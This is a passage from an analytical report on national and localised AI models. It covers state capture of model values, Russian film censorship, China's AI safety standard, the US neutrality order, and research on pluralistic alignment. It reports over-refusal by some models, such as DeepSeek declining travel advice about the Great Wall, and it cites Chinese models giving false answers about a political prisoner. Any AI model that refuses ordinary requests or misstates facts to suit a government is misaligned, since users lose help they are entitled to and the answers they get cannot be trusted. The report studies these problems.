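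This advantage will probably matter most to determined users. Most people use the assistant that comes with their phone, job or school, and few will install a private model just to ask a forbidden question. A state that can shape the popular assistants may therefore influence most conversations even if it can't stop private ones. Such a state has good reason to negotiate with global companies even when it could build its own model.

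### Localised models and models trained from scratch

Localisation gives a government a leading model quickly, and the company pays for most of the updates. A state that pretrains its own model must keep paying to replace it. Many governments that try both will probably stop funding new national models within a few years.

At the end of 2028, more countries will have a localised model than a national one. A localised model is one that a foreign company has adapted for the country under an agreement with a public body. The company or public body must confirm that the company changed the model's training, instructions or reference material for that country, and a translated interface is not enough. A national model is a state-backed model that domestic developers pretrained from scratch and updated in 2027 or 2028. Models that domestic developers adapt from foreign open-weight models count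 as neither. A country that has both a localised and a national model counts in both totals. The prediction fails if at least as many countries have a national model as a localised one.

Nationally trained models are probably ahead of localised versions of foreign models now. Switzerland has Apertus, the UAE has Falcon, and South Korea is paying several teams to train models from scratch. The clearest localised examples are the Estonian pilot and the reported Emirati version of ChatGPT, though OpenAI said in February that it was exploring pilots with other countries. The prediction that localisation will overtake national training will fail if the localised versions remain small experiments, or if governments decide that depending on a foreign company is too risky. The UAE gives the prediction some support, because it has enough money and expertise to train its own models and still wanted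 a localised ChatGPT.

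## How protection of culture becomes control of opinion

The reported plan for an Emirati ChatGPT raises the question of whose values a national model follows, because a monarchy's political line may differ from the values of the people who live under it. State capture of model values occurs when those in power use national tuning to serve their own interests rather than to reflect the public's values. Few governments would announce this aim, and some may sincerely want to protect their culture at first. But under a law that protects national values, someone has to decide what those values are.

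### How a vague rule leads to self-censorship

The process usually starts with a law that protects national values without defining them closely. An official then decides, case by case, whether a work conforms to those values. Because the law is vague, a company that is refused has little basis for a challenge in court. The company also depends on the official's permission or on state money, and it has often spent most of its budget by the time it applies. It therefore removes anything the official might reject, including material the official would have allowed.

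Suppose a film will earn $5 million with a licence and nothing without one. One scene adds $100,000 to the expected earnings but raises the chance of refusal by 3 percentage points. That added risk costs the producer $150,000 on average, which is more than the scene brings in. The producer therefore cuts the scene, even though the official's decision would have been the same 97 times in 100, and the cut does not appear in any count of banned films.

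AI developers have even more reason to be cautious than filmmakers, who can check a film's few risky scenes before release. A popular chatbot gives millions of answers a day that nobody at the company has read. The easiest precaution is to block a whole subject, which loses the company little revenue because few customers pay for a chatbot to discuss a minister's finances.

### What makes capture cheap

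A government can also silence the media by rewarding them. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when this works in a democracy without formal censorship. In the model, news outlets have proof that a politician is bad, and the politician offers each a reward for keeping quiet. The reward can be cash or, more subtly, a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses.

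If four of five newspapers keep quiet, the fifth can have the story and its whole audience to itself. The politician must therefore pay every newspaper as much as it would earn by being the only one to publish. Silencing all of them is worthwhile if:

*n × τ × a < r*

Here n is the number of outlets, a is what an outlet would earn by being the only one to publish the story, r is what staying in office is worth to the politician, and τ (tau) is what the politician must spend to give an outlet one dollar of benefit. Suppose a is $10 million, r is $95 million, and τ is 2. Each newspaper then costs $20 million to silence, so the politician can afford to silence four but not five. If τ falls to 1 because the state has an easier way to pass on money, the politician can afford nine.

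Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, unless they have real independence, as the BBC does, and higher for foreign owners, who owe the government less. They also conclude that barriers to entry, such as limits on foreign ownership, make capture easier. Their data from 88 countries fit the model. Where the state held a large share of the newspaper market, the president or prime minister had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, against 5.2 elsewhere. They call this evidence crude, and another possible explanation is that rulers took over the newspapers after many years in office.

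Under the model, ordinary protection of a national AI industry may make capture cheaper. Shutting out foreign assistants reduces n, and subsidies or state contracts lower τ because they give the ministry a legal way to reward the company. Access to state data can also serve as a reward. The earnings at stake are probably smaller for a chatbot company than for a newspaper. Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because each one that people use is another outlet to silence.

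Besley and Prat assume that the politician must pay for silence. A state that licenses the product can instead threaten to withhold permission, which costs much less.

### Russia's film law in practice

Since 1 March 2026, Russia has banned the distribution of films that discredit "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" or promote rejecting them. The law covers cinemas and online services. According to Meduza's *Russia bans distribution permits for films that discredit ‘traditional values’*, streaming platforms have 24 hours to stop showing a film if the culture ministry revokes its certificate, and social networks must look for offending material themselves. The protected values include patriotism and a strong family, so a strict official could treat a drama about divorce as a violation.

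For films that have no certificate, the ministry relies on complaints. Bondarev (2026), in *Ministry of Culture publishes procedure for complaint-based content checks*, explains how this works:

1. Anyone may send the ministry a complaint in any form, with a link to the film. The order doesn't specify whether complainants must give their names.
2. The ministry has 20 working days to deal with it, or 30 if the work lasts seven hours or more, as many series do.
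3. A council of experts assesses the work, but its opinion is only advisory.
4. If the ministry finds a violation, it informs the media regulator, and platforms must remove the work within 24 hours. No court order is necessary.

By April nobody had publicly reported a complaint under this procedure, and the ministry had not published a list of the experts who would review complaints. But the ministry was already refusing certificates under its older licensing procedure, which it used to block *Nuremberg*, a drama about the trials of Nazi leaders, and *Leaving North Korea*, a documentary.

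The ministry did not invoke the new values clause in either case. *Ministry of Culture refuses and withdraws film distribution certificates* (Bondarev, 2026) reports that it cited only a catch-all provision that allows refusal "in other cases determined by federal laws", without naming a law. The ministry had used the same provision in October 2025 against Jafar Panahi's *It Was Just an Accident*, which had won the main prize at Cannes. Officials therefore had wide discretion before the values law took effect. So far the law may have mattered more as a warning to the industry than as a ground for refusal.

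The law also came with a new power to withdraw certificates. The news outlet Verstka searched the official register and found that at least seven films had lost theirs after 1 March, including works by Xavier Dolan and Céline Sciamma. The ministry had not published the orders, and the register listed no reasons. Global Voices' *Forbidden movies* describes similar uncertainty about *Splitsville*, a comedy about open relationships. The ministry reportedly rejected it for discrediting traditional values but announced no official reason.

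Meduza's *Russia drafts guide on making films and TV series* reports that films on Russian streaming platforms had started to carry notices of missing scenes before the law took effect in March. The draft guide advises studios to show the family as a "bastion of stability", avoid "caricatured" grandparents and leave out "shouting scenes". Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the information committee in the lower house of parliament, denied that his committee had written it. He said that the industry was trying to create clear rules for itself and that nobody planned to make them compulsory. Even if that is true, no law mentions shouting, and the industry would have less reason to write such a guide if it knew what the ministry would reject.

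Controls on opinion and ordinary protection may soon reinforce each other. In March 2026 a bill in parliament would have let the ministry refuse foreign films that demean "the dignity of the Russian person", and President Putin pressed the government to prepare quotas for foreign films. Distributors competing for a limited number of places would have another reason to choose inoffensive films.

The Russian government presents these measures as a defence against foreign influence. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that GigaChat and ChatGPT had "a different understanding of good and evil". Small Wars Journal's *AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) traces this view to military thinking after the Moscow protests of 2011, when the leadership came to see Western values as a way to destabilise the regime. Russia's AI law uses the same phrase about traditional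 values as the film law. Its draft examination would at least involve published questions, unlike the film ministry's decisions.

### What China tests

China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register before launch. The government also lists innovation, privacy and public safety as aims of the rules. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, an analysis by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

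A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 spells out these duties. CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks that a model's answers should avoid. Eight come under core socialist values, ranging from promoting terrorism or pornography to "harming the national image". The other 23 concern subjects that many governments regulate, such as discrimination, privacy, trade secrets and unreliable medical information.

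Under the standard, developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. To check this, the standard recommends at least 2,000 test questions, updated every month, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. It also recommends two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website on AI compliance, a model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

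Some of the questions that a model should answer are about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. The model has to discuss the political system without harming the national image.

A company can test its model against these numbers before it applies, so the Chinese procedure is more predictable than the Russian film ministry's. But the company must still guess what harms the national image, and it compiles its own list of keywords. It will probably get into more trouble for a missing keyword than for an unnecessary one. The limit on wrongful refusals discourages excessive blocking, but only on the subjects in the test. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) also questions how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

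### What the United States asks of its suppliers

The stated aim of the American order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is for agencies to get reliable answers "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". Its truth-seeking principle calls for models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Its ideological neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

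In December 2025 the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to ask suppliers for basic documents, including a usage policy and a technical description of the model, and for a way for users to report violations. An agency that needs more can ask about the model's standing instructions, filters and bias tests, and about any changes made to satisfy another government, but it should avoid demanding the model's parameters. Contracts must let the agency end the deal if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) had added these requirements to its purchasing guidance by May.

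The guidance sets no pass mark and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It leaves each agency to judge what counts as an "ideological dogma". The original order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example, but Vought's version omits this example. A supplier could reasonably infer that the government would object more to progressive opinions than to conservative ones. In this respect the neutrality rule is as vague as a clause on traditional values.

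The three governments' rules differ greatly in scope, however.

| Rule | What it covers | What can happen after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's film law | Films for the public, in cinemas and online | Nobody may show the film |
| China's AI rules | AI services for the public | The regulator can fine the company or shut it down |
| US order on neutrality | Language models that federal agencies buy | The agency ends the contract |

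The American rule does not restrict sales to the public, but a purchasing rule becomes more like a licence as the government's share of the market grows. If Russia reserves schools, hospitals and state offices for approved models, a developer that fails the values examination may lose most of its customers even without a formal ban.

### Whether states already shape models' answers

A state can influence a model without regulating it, by controlling the press the model learns from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in six studies, five of them on China. They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or that an official app had distributed, then looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, an open collection of text for training models.

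They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still train on most of the copied text.

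Waight and colleagues next tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further pretrained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

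Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. The researchers then tested GPT and Claude models on 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its language favoured its rulers compared with the answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

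The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. People who write in Vietnamese, for example, may think better of Vietnam's government than foreigners who write about it in English. The Llama experiment makes state media a more likely cause, but that model had previously been trained on little Chinese text, which may have made it easier to influence. Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on commercial models has so far been unintentional. Even so, the effect weakens the case for letting ministries assemble free national text collections, because a collection chosen by a ministry could spread the government's views to foreign models as well as domestic ones.

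Regulation appears to have a more direct effect. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the models refused to answer at very different rates.

| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
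| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0% to 3% |

Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu tested several other explanations. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, so Chinese training text could account for part of the difference between Chinese and American models. But the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of models. The groups differed far less on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology doesn't explain the result. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, possibly because it came out before the 2023 rules took effect or because of its academic origins.

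DeepSeek even refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. This is one anecdote, but vague rules encourage this kind of excessive caution. Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. The models are also old now, and the researchers tested them through programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps most people use.

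Governments are not the only source of political differences between models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But two American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, also differed significantly from each other, with Gemini more favourable to people associated with progressive causes.

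Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, and a model's ratings of its own text may be unreliable. They conclude that neutrality has no agreed definition, so rules enforcing it invite political abuse. This criticism applies to the American order, though the order's limited scope makes abuse less harmful.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* tested moral values and found that Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, which also contrasts with the findings on China. Together the studies suggest that Chinese controls have changed what models write about politics much more than their everyday values. Researchers could use a similar comparison to look for capture elsewhere. If a national model differs from foreign ones mainly on family life or religion, and its answers are closer to the public's answers in independent surveys, the tuning may reflect public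 values. If it differs mainly on the government's record, the tuning probably serves the government.

### Safeguards from cultural policy

Democracies that fund culture have often tried to keep ministers out of individual decisions. When Britain set up its Arts Council in 1946, the government set the budget and the council chose which artists to support. A similar body could fund a national model, select its training texts and write the test questions. In Besley and Prat's terms, this raises τ, because a minister who wants to reward an obedient developer no longer decides who gets the money.

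This protection lasts only as long as politicians respect it. A Polish law of January 2016 let the treasury minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio. In Hungary, parliament elected the members of a new media council by a two-thirds majority in 2010, when the governing party held two-thirds of the seats. Even in Canada, ministers told the broadcasting regulator to reverse its streaming decision within thirteen days. Fixed terms for the body's members and a multi-year budget would slow interference, and opposition parties could appoint some of the members.

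Courts can offer stronger protection, at least against licensing. In 1951 New York State withdrew the licence of Roberto Rossellini's film *The Miracle* because officials considered it "sacrilegious". The US Supreme Court ruled the following year that a state could not ban a film on that ground. In 1965 it required censors who wanted to stop a film to go to court promptly and prove their case. Under Russia's complaint procedure, by contrast, the platform must remove the film without any court having reviewed it.

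The US Supreme Court has been more tolerant of vague conditions on public money. In 1998 it upheld a law requiring the federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse values when awarding grants. The Court reasoned that imprecise criteria do less harm when the government is a patron than when it is a regulator. An AI company might therefore find it harder to challenge a purchasing rule than a licensing rule, even if both used the same words.

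Published criteria help companies and outsiders check officials' decisions, as Canada's four questions about a song do. But China publishes its standard too, and that doesn't help a user who wants an honest answer about a political prisoner. Publication helps most when outsiders can also compare a model's answers with those of other models. Buyl and colleagues recommend that governments require disclosure of the choices that affect a model's politics, and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. The American guidance provides for some disclosure, since agencies can ask what a supplier changed for a foreign government, but it doesn't require agencies to publish the changes they request themselves.

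The clause that forbids states from invoking the UNESCO convention against human rights is probably the weakest of these safeguards, because citizens can't use it to bring a case. China joined the convention in 2007, but Russia never has. The clause may still help domestic critics argue that the convention doesn't support censorship as a form of cultural protection.

### Where capture is most likely

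Independent courts, competition among AI assistants and a critical press tend to be weakest where rulers have most to gain from using cultural rules to control opinion. Where these safeguards exist, a requirement that AI reflect national values may cause some silly refusals and a few lawsuits. The same requirement is much more dangerous where one or two companies that depend on the state supply the assistants and journalists can't report on what the models leave out.

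The prediction concerns countries where, at the end of 2028, a public authority must approve a model's answers before the model can reach the public or qualify for state use. For each country, researchers would put the same questions about documented scandals and failures of the current leadership to the most widely used approved model and to a leading foreign model that didn't need approval. In most of the countries where the World Press Freedom Index rates conditions as "difficult" or "very serious", the approved model will refuse or leave out the main criticism at least twice as often as the foreign one. The gap will be smaller than that, or absent, in most of the countries rated "satisfactory" or "good". The prediction fails if either statement is wrong, although the second will remain untested if no country with either of those ratings adopts an approval rule.

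China fits this pattern so far. It has one of the lowest press freedom scores in the world, and in Pan and Xu's test DeepSeek refused more than ten times as often as any of the American models. Russia is also in the lowest press freedom category. Its treatment of films suggests that its approved models will avoid criticizing the leadership, but the first approvals can't come before March 2027.

The United States falls outside the prediction because agencies don't have to approve a model's answers in advance, and because the index rated its press freedom "problematic" in 2025, which puts it between the two groups. The most likely exception to the second statement would be an elected government with a vague neutrality rule and one dominant supplier. A free press there could expose the missing answers, but the supplier would still risk losing its contract.

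## Whether national tuning serves people whose values differ

A government could honestly tune a model to its people's values and many of them would still reject its answers, because people in every country disagree with each other. Pluralistic alignment means building AI that serves people with different values, rather than AI tuned to one average set of values. Whether national tuning helps with that depends largely on whether values differ more between countries or within them.

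### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three ways in which a model can deal with disagreement:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
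- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a particular viewpoint, such as a philosophy, a value or a group's outlook.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 30% of Danes hold an opinion, the model expresses it 30% of the time.

If a model presents a range of reasonable answers, somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives fringe claims equal coverage. Steering a model towards a broad group risks stereotyping its members. A model that matches a population will also repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

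In national tuning, the state or the company usually chooses the viewpoint for the user, which removes much of the benefit of steering. Sorensen and colleagues want steerable models because a model fixed on one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. A model fixed on the national outlook has the same fault for citizens in the minority. Russia's planned examination, with its reference answers, would reward such a model. OpenAI's rules for the consumer version of ChatGPT are closer to Overton pluralism, since even localised versions must present the main arguments fairly.

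A state could also aim for one of the other two forms within its borders. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort research by form and by whose views the model should reflect: a general population's, a country's or a subgroup's. Of the 38 entries in their grid, 17 concern countries, but none of these tests whether a model covers the range of views held within a particular country, which may be the most useful test for a democracy with divided opinions.

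Ordinary post-training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers with survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany, before and after post-training. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the distance between Google's Gemma and the Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and its distance from the American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The other models also moved away from all three countries, and their answers became less varied. These models are old, but a ministry that sets values in post-training risks replacing a narrow foreign outlook with a narrow national one.

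### A worked example with two countries

Suppose countries A and B each have 10 million adults, and every adult asks a chatbot whether to take in an ageing mother or find her a good care home. In A, 60% favour taking her in and 40% favour the care home. In B, the shares are reversed.

One way to judge a model is to count the people who get a recommendation they disagree with. Another is total variation distance, which compares the model's mix of answers with the country's mix of opinions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a complete mismatch. In A, a model that always recommends taking the mother in is 40 percentage points too high on that answer and 40 too low on the other, so its distance is 0.4.

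| Approach | People who get an answer they reject | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global model that always recommends taking her in | 10 million | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One global model that gives each answer half the time | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two models, each giving its country's majority answer | 8 million | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two models, each matching its country's mix of opinions | 9.6 million | 0 | 0 |

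Compared with the first global model, tuning to each majority changes nothing in A. In B it helps 6 million people and harms 4 million, a net gain of 2 million out of 20 million.

The models that match each country's opinions have a perfect distance score, but they give 1.6 million more people an answer they reject than the majority models do, because they vary their answers without knowing who is asking. In A, someone in the majority has a 40% chance of getting an answer they reject, and someone in the minority has a 60% chance. With the majority models, the same 8 million people get an answer they reject every time they ask this question. A government can make either kind of model look better by reporting only one of these measures.

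A model could include everyone's view by explaining both options, but some users want a recommendation, and an AI agent that books a place in a care home has to choose one.

National tuning helps more when opinion differs more between the countries. If opinion were split 90/10 in A and 10/90 in B, a single global answer would still fail 10 million people, while two models, each tuned to its country's majority, would together fail only 2 million. If both countries were split 60/40 in the same direction, national tuning would add nothing.

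### How much values differ between and within countries

In the original example, the country people live in explains only 4% of the variation in their opinions, and the real figure for many values is similar. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found that countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Only values concerning conformity seemed likely to be both shared within a culture and different between cultures.

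According to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), Fischer and Schwartz's work implies that country explains on average 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals. In a world of two equal countries and two possible answers, 2% would correspond to a 57/43 split in one country and 43/57 in the other, and 12% to splits of about 67/33 and 33/67. Tuning to each country's majority would help, but it would still give between 33% and 43% of people an answer they reject, compared with 50% without tuning.

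Averages of abstract values may understate the differences that matter to a chatbot's users. Users mostly ask a chatbot what to do, so it has to turn values into behaviour. Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and Britain for situations in which particular values were important, and found several meaningful differences between countries in the behaviour students associated with the same value. They also cite research showing that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans but support gender equality less.

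Countries also differ much more on some subjects than on others. *A New Way to Look at the Data* measured how much people's answers overlap between countries. The average overlap across 22 subjects was 84%, but on abortion, homosexuality and similar questions it was 6% between the most distant countries, with Pakistan at one extreme and the Netherlands and Sweden at the other. On such questions, a single global default will be far from the values of people in some countries.

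Differences between countries have also grown. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed survey answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread between countries' average views on homosexuality increased by 141%, while disagreement within countries showed no general trend. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) reports a 28% increase across all 40 of the survey's value questions. Most of that increase came in the earlier waves, so it may not continue.

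Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries whose citizens agree with each other, such as Sweden, Norway, China and Ghana, tend to differ more from the rest of the world. National tuning should work best in these countries, because most citizens would accept the majority's answer and a foreign default would suit them poorly. It should work worst in places like India and South Africa, which are divided internally but close to the world average overall.

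Country matters more in the newest European evidence than it did in Fischer and Schwartz, although the two measure different things. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. How well a model matched a person depended about as much on the person's country as on 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and social characteristics together explained the match substantially better than either did alone. Models matched richer and better-educated people more closely, and a model tuned to the average Pole could still match rich Poles better than poor ones.

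A person's nationality is therefore a weak guide to most of their values, but a better one to their views on sex, family and authority. The wrong advice on these subjects can also do the most harm to someone in the minority, such as a gay teenager in a conservative country.

### Why tuned models exaggerate a group's views

The worked example assumed that developers can hit their target exactly. In practice, telling a model about a user's group can make it treat the user as a typical member. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, with details such as age, education and continent. It then compared the models' answers to 55 of the survey's questions with the answers each person had given.

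The profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, but they could also make people seem more typical of their group than they were. With a large Qwen model, the answers generated for 83% of people were closer to their group's typical view than the people's own answers were. The rate was about 50% when people were compared with other members of their own group. GPT-5.1 reached 81%, although the profiles raised the correlation between its answers and people's own only from 0.58 to 0.61. The profiles gave people's continents, not their countries, so this is indirect evidence about national tuning.

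Models can also misrepresent how much countries differ. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) tested methods of making models imitate survey respondents from various countries. Across 36 combinations of country and model, one method exaggerated the differences in 33 and another understated them in 33. A third did better, but it was within the human range in only 20.

It would also be hard to build a model with the worked example's exact 60/40 split by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning often exaggerates the slant of the training examples.

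### What a nation can offer

The case for national tuning doesn't require everyone in a country to agree. An elected parliament has more of a mandate from its citizens than a foreign company does. A Mongolian who dislikes ChatGPT's advice, for example, can't vote out OpenAI's board. But the parliament's mandate is rather general, because people who chose a government for its tax policy have not endorsed its views on divorce.

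Citizens also live under the same law whatever they believe. Advice about inheritance, abortion or dismissal has to begin with what the law allows, so the state is the right unit for tuning it. A Dutch doctor and an Irish one need different answers about euthanasia even if they have the same moral views.

Language is another good reason for national tuning. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, complain that a small number of Western developers decide what counts as harm, humour or a threat in Kannada, Amharic or Icelandic. A safety filter may recognise every word in a sentence and still miss an insult based on caste. But only Icelandic belongs more or less to one nation-state. Kannada is one of many languages in India, and Amharic one of many in Ethiopia. The argument is therefore often a better case for tuning AI to a language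 community than to a state.

Several national models would also reduce the damage from a single foreign default model. If everyone uses the same model, its mistakes about marriage or old age reach every country at once. Some of these mistakes already look systematic. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that models' advice was more individualist than local values in Nigeria and India. Competing models let people switch, provided that the state allows them to use more than one.

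### Whom the national average leaves out

A model can match a country's opinions closely while leaving out a minority's view completely. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group in which 70% choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% never gives the third answer, yet its distance from the group's actual answers is only 0.1, which most officials would probably accept.

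A perfect national score can hide larger errors within groups. In another of their examples, a population consists of two equal groups, one with 80% support for a proposal and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still produces the correct 50/50 split overall, but its distance from each group is 0.6. Something similar could happen if a model guessed users' regions from their dialect and relied on outdated stereotypes. A ministry would notice only if it tested the groups separately, and testing small groups requires larger surveys than most countries run.

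Dissenters have a different problem, because they want help with their disagreement with the majority. Someone leaving a religion or refusing an arranged marriage gains little from a model that repeats what most people around them think. Where a government also controls the model's values, the official view may not be the majority's.

It is unclear which nation's values a model should use for migrants, the about 300 million people who live outside the country of their birth. When a woman in Berlin asks in Turkish about her daughter's boyfriend, a model could apply German norms because of her location or Turkish norms because of her language, but she may not share either. In the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, so an assistant tuned to Emirati values would suit a small share of its potential users.

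Stateless peoples have no government to ask for AI tuned to their values. Around 30 million Kurds, possibly more, live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and each country's model could describe them differently without any Kurdish institution approving the description. The Sámi are likewise spread across Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia.

Federal countries have a milder version of this problem. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) include "normative alignment", meaning local languages, values and cultural priorities, among the four pillars of AI sovereignty. But they ask whose values a sovereign Indian model would embed and with what democratic legitimacy. India's central government controls AI policy and infrastructure, while the states are often responsible for questions of language and cultural acceptability. The framework in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*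 (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places national values below universal ones and above those of organisations, and explicitly leaves out individual values.

### Kymlicka's test

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished external protections from internal restrictions. External protections shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, as when a law stops outsiders from buying an Indigenous community's land. Internal restrictions limit the freedom of the group's own members, for instance by punishing those who change religion. Kymlicka argued that liberals should accept external protections that make groups more equal and reject restrictions that stop members from questioning and revising their traditions.

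Kymlicka wrote mainly about minorities within a state, but a small country facing a few American and Chinese AI companies is in a somewhat similar position. The test sorts proposals for national AI fairly well.

| Measure | Whose choices it limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for an open collection of text in the national language | Nobody's | Passes |
| Require foreign chatbots to work well in that language | Foreign companies' | Passes |
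| Start from national law and customs unless the user asks otherwise | Mainly companies' | Passes |
| Ban foreign assistants | Companies' and citizens' | Mostly fails |
| Stop models from questioning the official history or religion | Citizens' | Fails |

Some measures that protect a community from outsiders also restrict its own members. Kymlicka noted that when a community can't sell its land to outsiders, its members find it harder to borrow against that land. He regarded this as a side effect, not a reason to abandon the protection. A national default that users can change with a one-sentence instruction restricts them much less than a ban on foreign assistants, which takes away the alternative altogether.

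Governments can also misuse the test by describing every internal restriction as a defence against foreign values, as Russia's does. Whether citizens can still ask the model for the opposing view and get a fair account of it is therefore a better guide than the enemy the government names. If they can, the measure is probably a protection. Otherwise it restricts them, whoever wrote the original content.

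Norway may reasonably want AI that doesn't treat Norwegians as Americans, but the Sámi are a minority within Norway. A government that claims protection from foreign AI defaults has little ground for denying its own minorities the same protection from national ones.

### Alternatives to the nation as the unit

Letting users choose is the most direct alternative. If everyone in the worked example told the model which view to start from, nobody would get an answer they reject. But many people never change a default. If a quarter of those who reject the default answer changed the setting, 6 million people would still get an answer they reject under the two majority models, and 7.5 million would under the first global model. User choice helps under either arrangement, but a good default still matters.

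Companies have given users more choice over how a model talks than over its values. In August 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users four preset personalities, including a cynic and a nerd, which mainly changed its tone. Users can ask for a particular moral or political perspective, but they have to think to ask.

A model could instead infer a user's outlook from earlier conversations. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with chat histories, the share of people whom GPT-5.1 pulled towards their group's typical view fell from 81% to 32%. But its answers correlated less closely with people's own (0.54 and 0.57) than when it had no information about them (0.58). The conversations were synthetic and concerned careers and investments, so they may have revealed little about values. For now, asking users about their values seems safer than inferring them. But in a country that punishes dissent,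 a stored record of someone's values could be dangerous whether the model inferred it or the user supplied it.

Models that present several views need less personal information. Earlier systems presented several views by combining the output of separate models for different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to do this directly, which could make the approach practical for countries with little computing power. Someone still has to decide which opinions count as reasonable, and limits that seem obvious in Stockholm may exclude the views of most people in Lahore.

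Public deliberation is one way to set such limits. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave. It then changed parts of its Model Spec and declined or postponed other changes. Anthropic had run a similar exercise with about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained an experimental model on the principles they favoured. Both exercises showed that a company can turn public opinion into rules for a model, but in each case the company decided what to do with the results. OpenAI's sample was also too small to represent each country well.

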